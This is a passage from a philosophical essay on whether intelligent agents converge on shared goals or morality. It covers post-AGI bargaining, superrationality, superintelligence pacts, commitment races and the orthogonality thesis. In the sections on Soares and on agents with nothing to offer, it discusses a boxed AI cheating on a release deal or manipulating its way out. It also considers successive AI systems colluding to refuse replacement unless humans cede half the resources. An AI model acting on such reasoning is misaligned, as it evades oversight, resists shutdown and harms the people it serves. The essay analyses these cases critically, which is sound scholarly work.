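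However, he uses "egalitarian" to mean that people's gains over the status quo are proportional to weights their culture assigns them. He accepts that these weights reflect who already has power, and says fairness helps to balance power but doesn't replace it. A king who starts with almost everything can therefore keep almost everything. This is a believable description of how societies work, but it won't satisfy anyone who hoped the veil would restrain the powerful.

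### Veils that really exist

Unlike the parties to the choice before birth, homeowners who buy insurance really don't know whose house lightning will strike, and they sign an actual contract that a court can enforce. Insurance also has to be bought in time. A man with a tumour after decades of smoking can't join a pool with healthy people on equal terms, though he might have been a reasonable risk at the age of ten.

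Constitutions can work similarly. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) compares Rawls with the economist James Buchanan, who also held that rules get their authority from people's choosing them under fair conditions. Buchanan did without a formal veil and relied on people's uncertainty about their own future circumstances. Suppose a governing party can seize its opponents' property, which brings it 1 and costs them 2. A party that expects to govern for a share p of the time favours a constitutional ban when

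2 × (1 − p) > p

so whenever p is below two thirds. A party that expects to govern forever has no such reason, and neither does a slave owner who knows that he will never be a slave.

*the singularity is a veil of ignorance* makes the bolder claim that the more people expect AI to transform society, the less their present position tells them about their future one, and that with complete uncertainty each person's self-interest would match the common good. This would be true if everyone were equally uncertain. But the owner of an AI company and a subsistence farmer can both be very unsure of their futures while the owner still has much better odds.

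### Sharing power before anyone has it

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines agreements that people could make before artificial general intelligence (AGI) but perhaps not afterwards. AGI is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The paper's main example is a deal between the United States and China. Each has an even chance of gaining an advantage so large that the other can't resist. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so they value r units at log₁₀(r).

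The gamble is then worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 to each side, the same as having 100 units for certain. If they agree to split the resources, each gets 5,000. Even when the odds are uneven, some deal is better for both sides than the gamble, but the gain is smaller.

| Chance that the US would win | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left over to divide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
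| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides would accept an even split as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. If one side is certain to win, a deal has no gains to divide, and that side is in the king's position. News about the race tends to push the odds towards one side or the other, so on average the gains from a deal shrink as the two sides wait. The side that is ahead might hold out for better terms, but the other can offer it a larger share to settle now.

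This depends on each side caring much less about the last unit than about the first. If both sides valued every unit equally, the gamble would already be worth about 5,000 to each, and they would gain nothing by splitting.

The two powers also have to keep the agreement, and sanctions and a bad reputation won't deter one of them once it is sure that it could take everything. Forethought suggests that they might grow in step, so that each can always punish the other, much as nuclear treaties preserved a balance between the superpowers. Each might install AI systems that would damage its own side if it broke the agreement. Or they might jointly build a real version of Alexander's god, a military force controlled by AI that would enforce the agreement.

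None of these works unless each side can check what the other has built, and a decisive technology may be easy to hide. A shorter agreement of perhaps 20 years would be less risky to sign, but whichever side was stronger when it expired would dictate the next one. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination would hold, but considers these deals both the most promising and the hardest to achieve.

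Other deals concern how much there will be to share. Suppose two people will each have 100 units if the future is rich and 10 if it is poor, with equal chances. One is cautious and the other doesn't mind risk. The cautious one can promise to give the other 30 units if the future is rich, in return for 8 if it is poor. This raises the other's average from 55 to 66. The cautious one's prospects were worth as much to them as a certain 31.6 units, and are now worth as much as a certain 35.5.

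People could even make trades that depend on the answer to a moral question. Suppose a woman and a man have 50 units of resources each. She thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is true, in which case resources can do 100 times as much good. He has no moral stake in whether it is true. They agree that she will give him 6 units if the theory is false, and he will give her all 50 of his if it is true. The good she can expect to do rises from 545 to about 1,040, and his expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4. They would need a judge, and Forethought proposes using an AI model they both trust to answer a question they agreed on in advance. That may be optimistic, since they would have to agree on what counts as settling a moral question.

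The main worry about all these deals is that people would make them before they were wise enough. They might later realize that a deal was a bad bet given what they could have known at the time, which is a more serious problem than regretting a reasonable bet because they lost it. Deals that people must make before they have had time to think also favour those who have already thought about them. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold them almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became enormously rich.

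Forethought therefore proposes tests of understanding, ways to void deals that were clearly misjudged from the start, and a cap, perhaps 10%, on the share of their future resources that people can stake. It favours allowing at least some early deals with these safeguards. Such deals also face legal obstacles, because courts often won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a source that doesn't exist yet.

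Forethought's basic case for early deals is that they improve the prospects of everyone who makes one and hurt nobody else. But if the United States and China take 5,000 units each, a third country with no chance of winning the race gets nothing. Self-interest gives the two powers no more reason to include it than it gave Person 100 to include the weakest third. Forethought expects a world with two great powers to leave more room for different values than a world with one. That may be true, but the third country would still have to rely on the two powers' goodwill.

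## Agreement between intelligent agents with different goals

The two great powers in Forethought's example need something to hold them to their deal, but very intelligent agents might not if each could predict what the other would do. Even if they started with completely different goals, they could then come to behave alike or even share a goal. This is the most ambitious version of the fifth step, in which other intelligent agents reason the same way and so converge.

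### Cooperating with people who think alike

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked twenty friends and colleagues to choose, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or defect. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* simplifies the game. A player who cooperates adds $2 to the winnings of each of the other 19, and a player who defects adds $5 to her own. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. But whatever the others do, each player is $5 better off if she defects.

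Hofstadter thought the players should all cooperate. If they are all rational, they will all reach the same answer, so each should pick the answer that is best when everyone picks it. He called this superrationality.

The players don't have to be exact copies of each other for this to work. Suppose that when Ann decides to cooperate, she takes this as evidence about the others, and her estimate of each one's chance of cooperating goes up by d. She expects to gain 19 × d × $2 and gives up $5, so cooperating is worthwhile when

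d > 5/38

or about 13 percentage points. A causal decision theorist sets d at zero, because Ann's choice has no effect on anyone else's, and defects.

Fourteen of Hofstadter's twenty players defected. Some of the six who cooperated had reasons other than Hofstadter's argument, such as not wanting to go on record in a magazine as a defector. One defector, Scott Buresh, came close to that argument. He assumed that everyone was thinking as he was, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and concluded that about a third of them would. He then took that number as given and saw that he would do better by defecting. He used his similarity to the others to predict them, but forgot that it also applied to his decision to defect.

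There is some evidence that people reason a little like Hofstadter. Oesterheld cites Prisoner's Dilemma experiments in which people defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know. A superrational player would also cooperate more when she doesn't know, because only then is her own choice evidence about the other player's. The usual explanation is that people were confused. Oesterheld doubts that people have strong intuitions of this kind in daily life. If he is right, someone who does reason this way can't expect most other people to do the same.

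No experiment can settle whether superrationality is correct. If Ann cooperates with an exact copy of herself and does well, a causal decision theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that Ann could have done better by defecting.

### Cooperating with strangers across the universe

Oesterheld thinks superrationality rarely matters between people who can reward and punish each other, and he is interested in agents who can never meet. Several theories in physics imply that the universe is enormous, or that there are many universes. If so, there are probably very many agents who reason roughly as we do. In a version of Hofstadter's game with a million other players, Ann should cooperate if d is above 2.5 in a million.

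Suppose an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with very little of it left. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or create a flourishing society of artists and scientists, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about such things. A second agent, who cares only about art, lives elsewhere in a world full of art and misery, and could easily relieve the misery. If the two reason alike, the first agent's decision to promote the second's goals is evidence that the second will promote hers.

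This gives them a reason to cooperate without communicating, but only because both care about what happens in places they can't reach. The selfish rich person from the start of the argument has nothing to gain from events in another galaxy. Each agent also has to guess what distant agents want.

Oesterheld argues that agents in this position should all maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's goals, without favouring their own. Suppose two agents will each choose between 10 units for themselves and 11 for the other. If both weigh their own goals even a fifth more heavily than the other's, both keep the 10 when they could each have had 11. He admits that he has no proof that favouring oneself always wastes something, but examples like this one make the claim plausible where the agents' positions are symmetrical.

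Instead of adding up everyone's goals, agents could look for rules that almost any agent would accept. One candidate is that nobody should enter another's territory, or tamper with another's mind, without permission. An agent can guess that its neighbours would like to be asked first without knowing whether they want art or paperclips. It might find such rules by considering what other agents would endorse when they reason about the same question, much as the participants do in the game from *Schelling Goodness*. Human moral philosophy may already do something similar.

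This requires much less knowledge of distant agents than trading with them does, and the rules it produces sound reassuringly ordinary. But our sense of what everyone would accept may be parochial, since distant civilizations might share strong views about something that has never occurred to us. An agent that has worked out the rule and is strong enough to ignore it also still needs a reason to obey it.

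### The pact of superintelligences

In *The Hour I First Believed*, Alexander imagines that humans build an AI system that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens build one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. When the two meet, both know that the paperclip system has a 60% chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they could rewrite themselves as a single system that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

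Suppose there are 100 units of resources to fight over and that a war would destroy 20 of them.

| | Paperclip system expects | Thumbtack system expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They fight | 0.6 × 80 = 48 | 0.4 × 80 = 32 |
| They merge | 60 | 40 |

An agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants thumbtacks would each do better by merging than by going to war. They could also avoid war by dividing the territory, but Alexander thinks merging is better still. The merged system can present a united front to any third party, and if some materials are better suited to paperclips and others to thumbtacks, it can use each accordingly.

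Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent had nothing to gain from changing its goals, but their proof assumed that nobody else could see how it had modified itself. Here each system changes its goals because the other can see the change and will do the same in return. Each adopts the new goal because doing so serves its old one. The systems converge in goals and not only in behaviour, since the result is one system that has both goals.

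It is harder than it sounds to write down a goal that leads to a 60–40 split. Suppose the merged system scores 0.6 for each unit it spends on paperclips and 0.4 for each unit it spends on thumbtacks. It will then spend everything on paperclips. Oesterheld notices the same problem when he tries to divide cakes by adding up weighted utilities. The weights produce a 60–40 split if the system values each further unit less than the one before. For example, if it maximizes

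0.6 × log(paperclips) + 0.4 × log(thumbtacks)

it will spend exactly 60 units on one and 40 on the other. Otherwise the two systems have to write the shares into the agreement, and then they have something closer to an ordinary treaty.

The merger also requires the two systems to agree on their odds of winning a war. If the paperclip system thinks it has an 80% chance and the thumbtack system thinks its own chance is 60%, they expect 64 and 48 units from a war, a total of 112 when there are only 100 to share. Alexander assumes that superintelligent systems would predict the war well enough to agree, but a system that is good at prediction may also be good at bluffing. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and that each may suspect the other of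 bluffing.

Alexander then extends the merger to every universe. A superintelligence can't reach other universes, but he supposes it could work out from first principles which other superintelligences probably exist, what they want, and how they would negotiate if they could. Each would then replace its own goals with an average of everyone's. He says joining this pact is always better than not joining, even on purely selfish grounds, so every sane superintelligence would join.

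That claim is too strong. A superintelligence that cares only about its own universe, and already controls all of it, would give up resources by joining and get nothing it wanted in return. One with wider interests has reason to join only if the others' joining depends on its own. Ann had the same difficulty with Ben. Alexander relies on prediction to create this dependence, so even though their universes never interact, the members must predict each other well enough to exclude anyone who would take the benefits and keep its old goals.

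### From unequal to equal weights

If the members' shares depend on their power, a system that could win 1% of a fight gets 1% of the result. To get from this to something like morality, Alexander suggests that the members might treat weakness as Ann treats Omega's coin. Each could agree to give weaker members more than their power would earn them, because it would have wanted the same if it had been weak. The pact would then maximize the total utility of everyone willing to join, as utilitarians think we should.

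Merging benefits both systems even after they know their strength, but adopting equal weights leaves the stronger one worse off. If a division by power would give one system 90 units and the other 10, an equal split gives the stronger system 40 fewer.

It is also unclear whether equal weights would be better before the systems know which of them will be the strong one. A system with an even chance of being the strong one expects 50 units under either set of weights. Like the two great powers, it has a reason to want the insurance of equal weights only if the last units matter less to it than the first, and they may all matter equally to a paperclip maximizer.

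Agents can also gain from an agreement when the same resource benefits one more than another. Oesterheld gives an example of two agents and a cake machine. One values a strawberry cake at 2 units and a vanilla cake at 1, and the other does the reverse. Tomorrow they will learn which flavour the machine makes. Each can then send either one cake to herself or 1.2 cakes to the other.

| What they do | Agent who gets her favourite flavour | The other agent | Average, before they know the flavour |
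| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each sends cake to herself | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Both send cake to whoever likes it more | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Before they know the flavour, both agents prefer the last arrangement. Once they know, the unlucky agent would do better on her own than under that arrangement. If they start negotiating only then, they can still agree to swap cakes, which is better for both than keeping their own. Oesterheld concludes that agents should become updateless before they learn anything that would shift the weights. An agent that has already learned such a thing can still ask, like the king, why it should act as if it had not.

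The members of the pact also have to agree on what "equal" means, because utilities have no common scale. Oesterheld considers setting everyone's best possible outcome at 1 and worst at 0, then adding up the utilities. Under this rule, a millionaire in a pact with a beggar might have to spend half her money on the beggar's goals and would receive very little in return, so she would refuse. He prefers weights that give every member the same gain from the agreement, perhaps adjusted for the resources each brings to it. That gives the millionaire a reason to take part, but it also means that her power affects the weights again.

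So the two parts of Alexander's argument are in tension. The more the terms reflect what members contribute, the clearer a powerful agent's reason to join. But if the terms are to count everyone equally, powerful agents have to reason from a time before they were powerful, and a superintelligence may always have been powerful. It would then need a prior over the agents it might have been, which raises the same problem of choosing a prior as the case of the unborn.

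### Agents with nothing to offer

Alexander expects his pact to look after ordinary mortals. Some of its members will have inherited kind goals from the species that built them. A species may also one day build a superintelligence that joins, and the pact might treat the species well now as part of that later bargain. Finally, mortals might become provisional members by advancing the pact's goals in places it can't reach. The first reason assumes that some members already care about mortals, and the other two require mortals to have something to contribute.

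Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, disputes the view that even an AI system that wants only paperclips would leave humanity a few stars. He accepts that such a system might cooperate with others like it in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, but only because it would get more paperclips that way. It would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will cooperate whatever the system does.

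In his view, people who build a powerful AI system without understanding it are in the rock's position. Suppose they keep one locked up and offer to release it in return for half the universe. They look it over, decide that there is a 50% chance that it will pay, and let it out, since a 50% chance of half the universe is worth a quarter of it. But they would also have released a system that looked the same to them and was going to cheat. So this system loses nothing by cheating and ends up with twice as many paperclips. It has a reason to pay only if the people can tell which systems would pay, and release only those. Soares thinks that anyone who understood artificial minds that well could build a friendly one instead. (He also thinks the system would manipulate its way out long before any of this.)

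This is a good argument, and it follows from how these agents reason. Ann pays Omega because Omega's behaviour depends on what she would do. People who can't predict a superintelligence can't make their behaviour depend on what it would do.

One commenter under the post hopes that, under a complete updateless theory, an agent should reason from a point where it didn't know which agent it was, but adds that this "could be crazy". A system reasoning from there might spare humans because it could have been one. Another commenter shares the intuition but sees no reason why a system would have to reason this way to become powerful. If a single system takes over, there may be no rivals to push it towards compassion. The first commenter weakly disagrees, but concedes that humans have come close to having such power without reasoning this way.

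The insurance also seems to need a partner that could have kept its side of the bargain. If the positions had been reversed, powerful humans would have had to decide whether to spare a helpless paperclip maximizer based on whether it would have spared them. If they couldn't predict that, the maximizer gains nothing by being merciful, just as the rich person gained nothing from giving when the poor person's predictions were no better than guesses.

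A more practical suggestion in the comments is that humanity might build friendly AI in some branches of a larger reality and fail in others. The successful humans could make some paperclips in their own world, and in return the paperclip maximizer would spare the humans in its world. The successful humans have something to offer, and they have a superintelligence to help them predict the other side. A reply objects that they could have used those resources to live well in their own world, at no risk. They would also have to make deals with many different systems, because only a few of the failed branches would contain paperclip maximizers, while others would contain systems that wanted giant gold obelisks or something else.

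Whether this insurance is worthwhile depends again on how much the last units matter. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible loses about as much in the good branch as she gains in the bad one. Another commenter would much rather be certain of a utopia for 100 million people, including loved ones, than accept a 99% chance of extinction for a 1% chance of any outcome, however good. For someone with those preferences, giving up a little in the good branch makes sense. The person who raised the objections grants that such a deal might get humans an asteroid in many places, but calls the prospect "pretty dicey".

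A different commenter thinks Soares has refuted the idea that humans would get half the universe, but not the idea that they would get a millionth or a trillionth of it, which might take only a tiny payment from somewhere or a tiny amount of concern. Soares answers that even one star system could be made into a lot of paperclips. The commenter also warns that a system willing to give humans such a small share might still kill a great many of them if they got in its way.

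Oesterheld argues that an agent may have reason to help others, including the weak, who can never help it back. He imagines a long line of players who don't know their places in it. Each can take $2 or give the next player $5. The player Ann helps can't repay her, but the player before her faces the same choice. If they reason alike, Ann's giving is evidence that the player before her gives too, and so that she will probably receive $5. She therefore gives.

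If the players know their positions, the first keeps the $2 because nobody stands behind her, and cooperation then fails player by player down the line, as it did among the hundred men ranked by strength. Alexander suspected that superrationality could restore cooperation. Oesterheld shows that this requires players who either don't know their positions or are already updateless when they learn them.

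Civilizations in a large universe could really be ignorant in this way. Oesterheld imagines one that meets a much more primitive neighbour and could easily destroy it for its resources. It doesn't know how it compares with civilizations it hasn't met, and if they reason as it does, sparing the neighbour is evidence that stronger ones will spare it. This gives the weak some protection regardless of what they can do. The argument is strongest where no one can be sure of being the most powerful, and a system that knows nothing is more powerful than it has much less reason for restraint.

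The protection also extends only to agents who would cooperate. On Oesterheld's account, superrationality gives no reason to help someone who would defect even against a copy of herself, however much she can suffer. Hens would get help only if some cooperating agent cared about them.

An agreement made behind a veil of ignorance can even work against outsiders. One of Soares's commenters imagines people who create AI systems one at a time and tell each to hand over nearly everything or be shut down and replaced by the next. All the systems that might be created could reason as if none existed yet. Each has only a small chance of being the one created, and all do better if they all refuse to take less than half, provided the people eventually give in. This agreement is fair to its members because none of them knows which will be created, but nothing in it protects the people, because they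 were never among the possible members.

### Two fair ways to divide a hundred units

Even agents who clearly belong in an agreement have to settle its terms. In Alexander's example, a war was worth 48 units to the paperclip system and 32 to the thumbtack system. Any division that gives each at least that much leaves neither worse off than war, so the paperclip system's share could be anything from 48 to 68, including the 60 it gets in Alexander's 60–40 split.

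DiGiovanni distinguishes bargaining problems from the problem in Hofstadter's game. In Hofstadter's game, the players all prefer universal cooperation to universal defection and only need a way to reach it. Agents who can read each other's programs may have one. In a bargaining problem, the agents disagree about which of several good outcomes to aim for, and being able to keep an agreement doesn't determine which one they should make.

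Game theorists have proposed several rules for choosing among possible agreements. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. A values every unit equally, while B has no use for more than 50.

The Nash solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the division at which the product of the two sides' gains is largest. If B gets y units, with y no more than 50, the product is

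(100 − y) × y

which is largest when y is 50. So each gets 50.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for. A could have hoped for 100 and B for 50, so

(100 − y) / 100 = y / 50

and y is about 33. A gets 67 and B gets 33, which is two thirds of the maximum for each. With two bargainers, this is the same as Gauthier's minimax relative concession.

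Both rules are reasonable. B can say that an equal split is the obvious one and that A has no right to more just because A wants more. A can say that an equal split gives B everything it could want while A gets half. Both rules are also impartial, in that A and B would swap shares if they swapped preferences. So A and B may both be committed to fairness, know the same facts, make no mistakes, and still disagree.

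If each insists on the rule that favours it, A demands 67 units and B demands 50. These demands total 117 units, so there is no deal and both get nothing.

### Commitment races

Even very intelligent agents could end up with nothing if each has to choose its demand before it learns the other's, although both would prefer either division. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B demands 50 | B demands 33 |
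| --- | --- | --- |
| A demands 67 | 0, 0 | 67, 33 |
| A demands 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 33 |

If A could see that B had irrevocably demanded 50, A's best response would be to accept 50. If B could see that A had demanded 67, B's best response would be to accept 33. This creates a commitment race, in which each agent wants to commit first and have the other find out. Each also has a reason not to look at what the other is doing, or even think about it too carefully, because an agent that adjusts to the other's demand is easy to exploit.

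An updateless agent doesn't abandon a good policy when it gets new information, but it chooses that policy using its prior, so two such agents can still fail to agree. Demanding 67 is better for A if the chance that B will settle for 33 is above 75%. Demanding 50 is better for B if the chance that A will settle for 50 is above two thirds. Suppose A starts out 80% confident that B will settle for 33, and B starts out 70% confident that A will settle for 50. Each then commits to its higher demand, which maximizes expected utility under its own prior, and they end up with nothing. DiGiovanni similarly argues that if two updateless agents both avoid conditioning on each other's demands, they are back to choosing simultaneously, and they needn't have the same priors.

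Updateless agents don't need to avoid information, because they can decide in advance how their demands will depend on what they learn. This prevents some stupid mistakes, such as committing to a demand because a better compromise hadn't come to mind. But A still has to decide in advance, using the beliefs it starts with, whether to give way if it learns that B has committed to 50. If A would give way, B has every reason to commit. If A would refuse and B has committed anyway, they reach no deal.

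DiGiovanni also discusses a popular proposal that he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and decision theory, and to others. Each agent demands what it thinks is fair and is more likely to reject an offer the more unfair it is. For example, B could accept A's demand for 67 only 70% of the time. A would then expect about 47, less than the 50 it could have had for certain, so it would gain nothing by asking for more.

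This works well against an agent that studies B's policy before choosing its demand. But B is supposed to choose its policy without being swayed by A's, so that A can't exploit it, and A may be doing the same. If A has already committed to 67, B's policy no longer deters it and only leaves them both with nothing 30% of the time. The problem would disappear if A and B reasoned so similarly that B's decision to be fair meant A would be fair too. DiGiovanni doubts that they would. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still differ in how they model the situation and what evidence they notice. An agent that expects its opponent to give way even has a reason to make its reasoning less like the opponent's.

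Yudkowsky has a cleverer proposal for agents who disagree about what is fair. Each begins with the division it considers fair and then makes a series of further offers. Each new offer costs the agent making it 2 units, say, and takes 1 unit away from the other. They settle where their offers meet. In the example, A starts from 67 for itself and 33 for B, and B starts from 50 each. They meet where A gets about 33 and B about 17. This wastes half of what they had, but it is much better than nothing. A also has no reason to exaggerate. If it had started by demanding 70, it would have ended up with 30, and if it had started from 50, it would have got 50. (A smaller penalty at each step would waste less.)

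DiGiovanni likes these properties but doubts that everyone would agree to the procedure. He imagines a friendly AI system facing one that wants paperclips. The paperclip system is confident that the friendly one would rather give in than fight. If the paperclip system accepts the procedure, the friendly system will know that disagreement is less dangerous and may ask for more. So the paperclip system refuses. The friendly system could promise not to ask for more than it would have without the procedure, but the paperclip system would then have to verify what the friendly one would have done in a situation that never arose.

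One reader asked DiGiovanni why humans should worry about this, since future AI systems will be better at bargaining theory than we are. He replied that commitment races are subtle, and that skill at other problems doesn't guarantee skill at this one. A system could also make commitments before it has thought very hard, or inherit bad ones from the people who built it. Greater intelligence may help less here than with problems in the natural world, because the difficulty comes from other agents, who may be getting more intelligent too.

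He still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time. Fair demands are safer than greedy ones because more agents will accept them. But this prediction depends on how much risk agents will take, and an agent with unusual goals or an unusual prior might find a greedy demand worth the risk.

It is also uncertain whether intelligent agents would become updateless. The usual argument is that updateless agents end up richer, so competition should favour them. DiGiovanni answers that a causal agent can get most of the same benefits by making commitments whenever others will see them and respond. A reader objected that an agent that does this behaves like an updateless one, so competition does favour updateless behaviour. DiGiovanni replied that the two still differ when no commitment was possible beforehand. An agent that finds itself facing Omega after tails, with no earlier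 chance to commit, loses $100 by paying. He thinks competition would, if anything, work against agents that pay in such cases. A superintelligence that has been powerful from the start and considers giving equal weight to the weak seems to be in much the same position as the agent facing Omega.

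## Whether intelligence changes an agent's goals

A superintelligence that has always been powerful may have no reason to bargain with anyone. It could still become moral if growing more intelligent changed what it wanted. Someone who learns enough arithmetic will see that 51 is not prime. Perhaps an agent that learned enough about the world would see in the same way that other people matter, and start to care about them.

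### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's (2012) orthogonality thesis, presented in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, a highly intelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

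The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wants to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it would still be true if nearly every superintelligence anyone built turned out to be kind.

The dispute is older than computers. David Hume thought that reason can tell us how to get what we want, but that a belief about what is good doesn't motivate anyone who lacks a corresponding desire. Immanuel Kant thought that reason also judges our ends, and that a fully rational agent would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings his kind of rationality with it, a much more intelligent machine should be much more moral. The second assumption needs as much support as the first. Kant's idea of reason may already include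 morality, and a machine might not need that kind of reason to design a better engine or a deadlier virus.

Bostrom thinks his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate people by themselves. A machine might have desires that always outweighed those beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming them. It might also work so differently from us that it had nothing we would call beliefs or desires. He also allows that there may be objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. An agent could still be superb at prediction and planning but lack whatever else it takes to understand those facts.

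This makes the thesis hard to refute, partly because it is such a modest claim. But anyone who expects intelligence to make agents moral still has to explain how skill at achieving one's goals would change those goals.

### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks reasoning tends to make people more impartial. In *The Expanding Circle* he argues that people at first cared only about their families and tribes, and gradually extended their concern to other nations and races. Singer (2015) suggests that if better reasoners are more impartial, superintelligent beings may do the most good they can without any special effort on our part.

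One argument that intelligence changes an agent's goals starts from pain. Ann knows what agony is like and treats her own as a reason to stop it. Ben's agony is just like hers, so consistency seems to require her to count his as well, unless she can point to a difference that matters. But a selfish Ann can reply that her pain gives her a reason and Ben's gives him one, which treats them both alike and leaves her free to ignore him. The argument doesn't apply to a paperclip maximizer that can't suffer, because it has no pain of its own to reason from.

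The evidence from human beings is mixed. People's concern for strangers has probably grown, but they also became richer and traded more with strangers over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much reasoning contributed. Ted Kaczynski was a gifted mathematician, yet he posted bombs to people. In *Twenty Questions*, the interviewing editors pointed out to Singer that many sophisticated people reject utilitarianism even though they appear to have reflected on it carefully.

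In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) says that intelligence alone would make AI systems safe for us only if three conditions held: there are moral truths that reason can discover, humans would benefit if AI systems acted on those truths, and AI systems would act on them once they knew them. He thinks any or all of these conditions may hold, but that it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on all of them.

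Even if intelligent agents converged on morality, the result might not be good for humans. Hendrycks imagines a utilitarian system that decides humans take up too much space and energy, and replaces them with digital minds that can feel more pleasure. Singer accepts something close to this. He thinks what matters is whether AI promotes the wellbeing of all sentient beings, and that the replacement of our species need not be a catastrophe.

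To act morally, a system must care about what is right as well as know it. The philosopher Peter Railton thinks the two may develop together. In a 2020 paper, he suggests that the ability to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may share a common root with the ability to respond to evidence, so that it would be hard to remove one without damaging the other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support.

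In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best papers on ethics ever published and have no wish to follow their advice. Dung is right about this distinction. A good con artist, for example, has to notice what frightens and hurts people, but needn't care about them. Railton, however, claimed only that moral abilities may develop by default along with other abilities, not that a superintelligence must be moral. Whether a system with those abilities would also care about others depends on how it learns, so we can't settle the question by defining terms.

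In 2018, the mathematician Olle Häggström set out a more ambitious argument, which tries to derive moral motivation from moral knowledge. If there are objective moral truths and they can be known, a superintelligence would know them. Moral internalism, in its strong form, holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. If this is also true, a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

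Both premises have substantial support among philosophers. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% towards the opposite view. Dung thinks that people who believe in objective moral truths are less likely to be internalists, so fewer probably accept both. Many internalists hold only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or rational in some further sense, and that other motives can outweigh them. This weaker view wouldn't be enough for the argument, since a superintelligence might not be psychologically normal.

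Dung thinks the argument fails even with strong internalism. Suppose a professor of ethics gives excellent advice but is never moved by it herself. Since she doesn't care whether she lies, a strong internalist has to say that she doesn't genuinely judge lying to be wrong and only uses the word "wrong" the way other people do. But she still lies, however we describe her. Similarly, if a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, strong internalism implies that it never genuinely judged killing to be wrong, but gives no reason to think this couldn't happen.

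The internalist can still insist that if such a machine makes no genuine moral judgments, humans can do something it can't, so it isn't superior to us in every way.

### What counts as intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon make a related objection to the argument that AI could destroy humanity. They think it uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people argue that a superintelligence would escape our control, they mean that it would surpass us in general intelligence, the kind humans have. When they argue that it could want nothing but paperclips, they mean skill at reaching given goals. But humans can also ask whether their goals are worth having. A machine that surpassed us at everything would be better at that too, and should notice that paperclips aren't worth it. As Dung reports their view, the orthogonality thesis is therefore false in the sense of "intelligence" that the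 argument needs.

Dung replies that being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give an agent a motive to change it. A paperclip maximizer would usually keep its goal for the same reason the realistic chess program left the bug alone. A critic in the forum thread *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suicide chess has nearly the same rules as chess, but the aim is to lose. Someone could understand the rules perfectly and find nothing in them that determines which game to play.

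The complaint probably doesn't undermine the original argument as a warning about danger, because a system could plan and predict well enough to overpower us without ever questioning its goals. But anyone who expects intelligent agents to converge has to say what they mean by intelligence. If it is skill at reaching goals, there is no obvious reason for agents' final goals to become more alike. If it includes judging goals well, intelligent agents may converge, but partly because the definition excludes agents that judge goals badly.

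Reflection does correct some faults. A commenter on the forum post *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* imagines an agent whose programmers made it certain that 51 is prime. If it builds a successor, it will leave that belief out, because it thinks any competent agent can work out that 51 is prime. The successor then works out that it isn't. A paperclip maximizer, however, will build its goal into its successor, because it doesn't expect a successor that wanted nothing in particular to discover that paperclips are worth making. Another commenter sees no systematic force that would push an AI system's highest goals in a particular direction, apart from random drift and edits by programmers.

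The case would be different for an agent that wanted to do whatever is right but didn't yet know what that was. It would treat its more specific goals as beliefs that might be mistaken and revise them as it learned more. But it would already care about morality.

### Learning what one wants

People seem to revise their final goals. In Dickens's story, Ebenezer Scrooge stops caring about money and starts caring about company, and we think he has learned something. Dung suggests that the real final goals of humans may be basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This isn't very convincing, because it leaves out most of what people live for. He also suggests that humans and machines may differ in this respect, which is possible.

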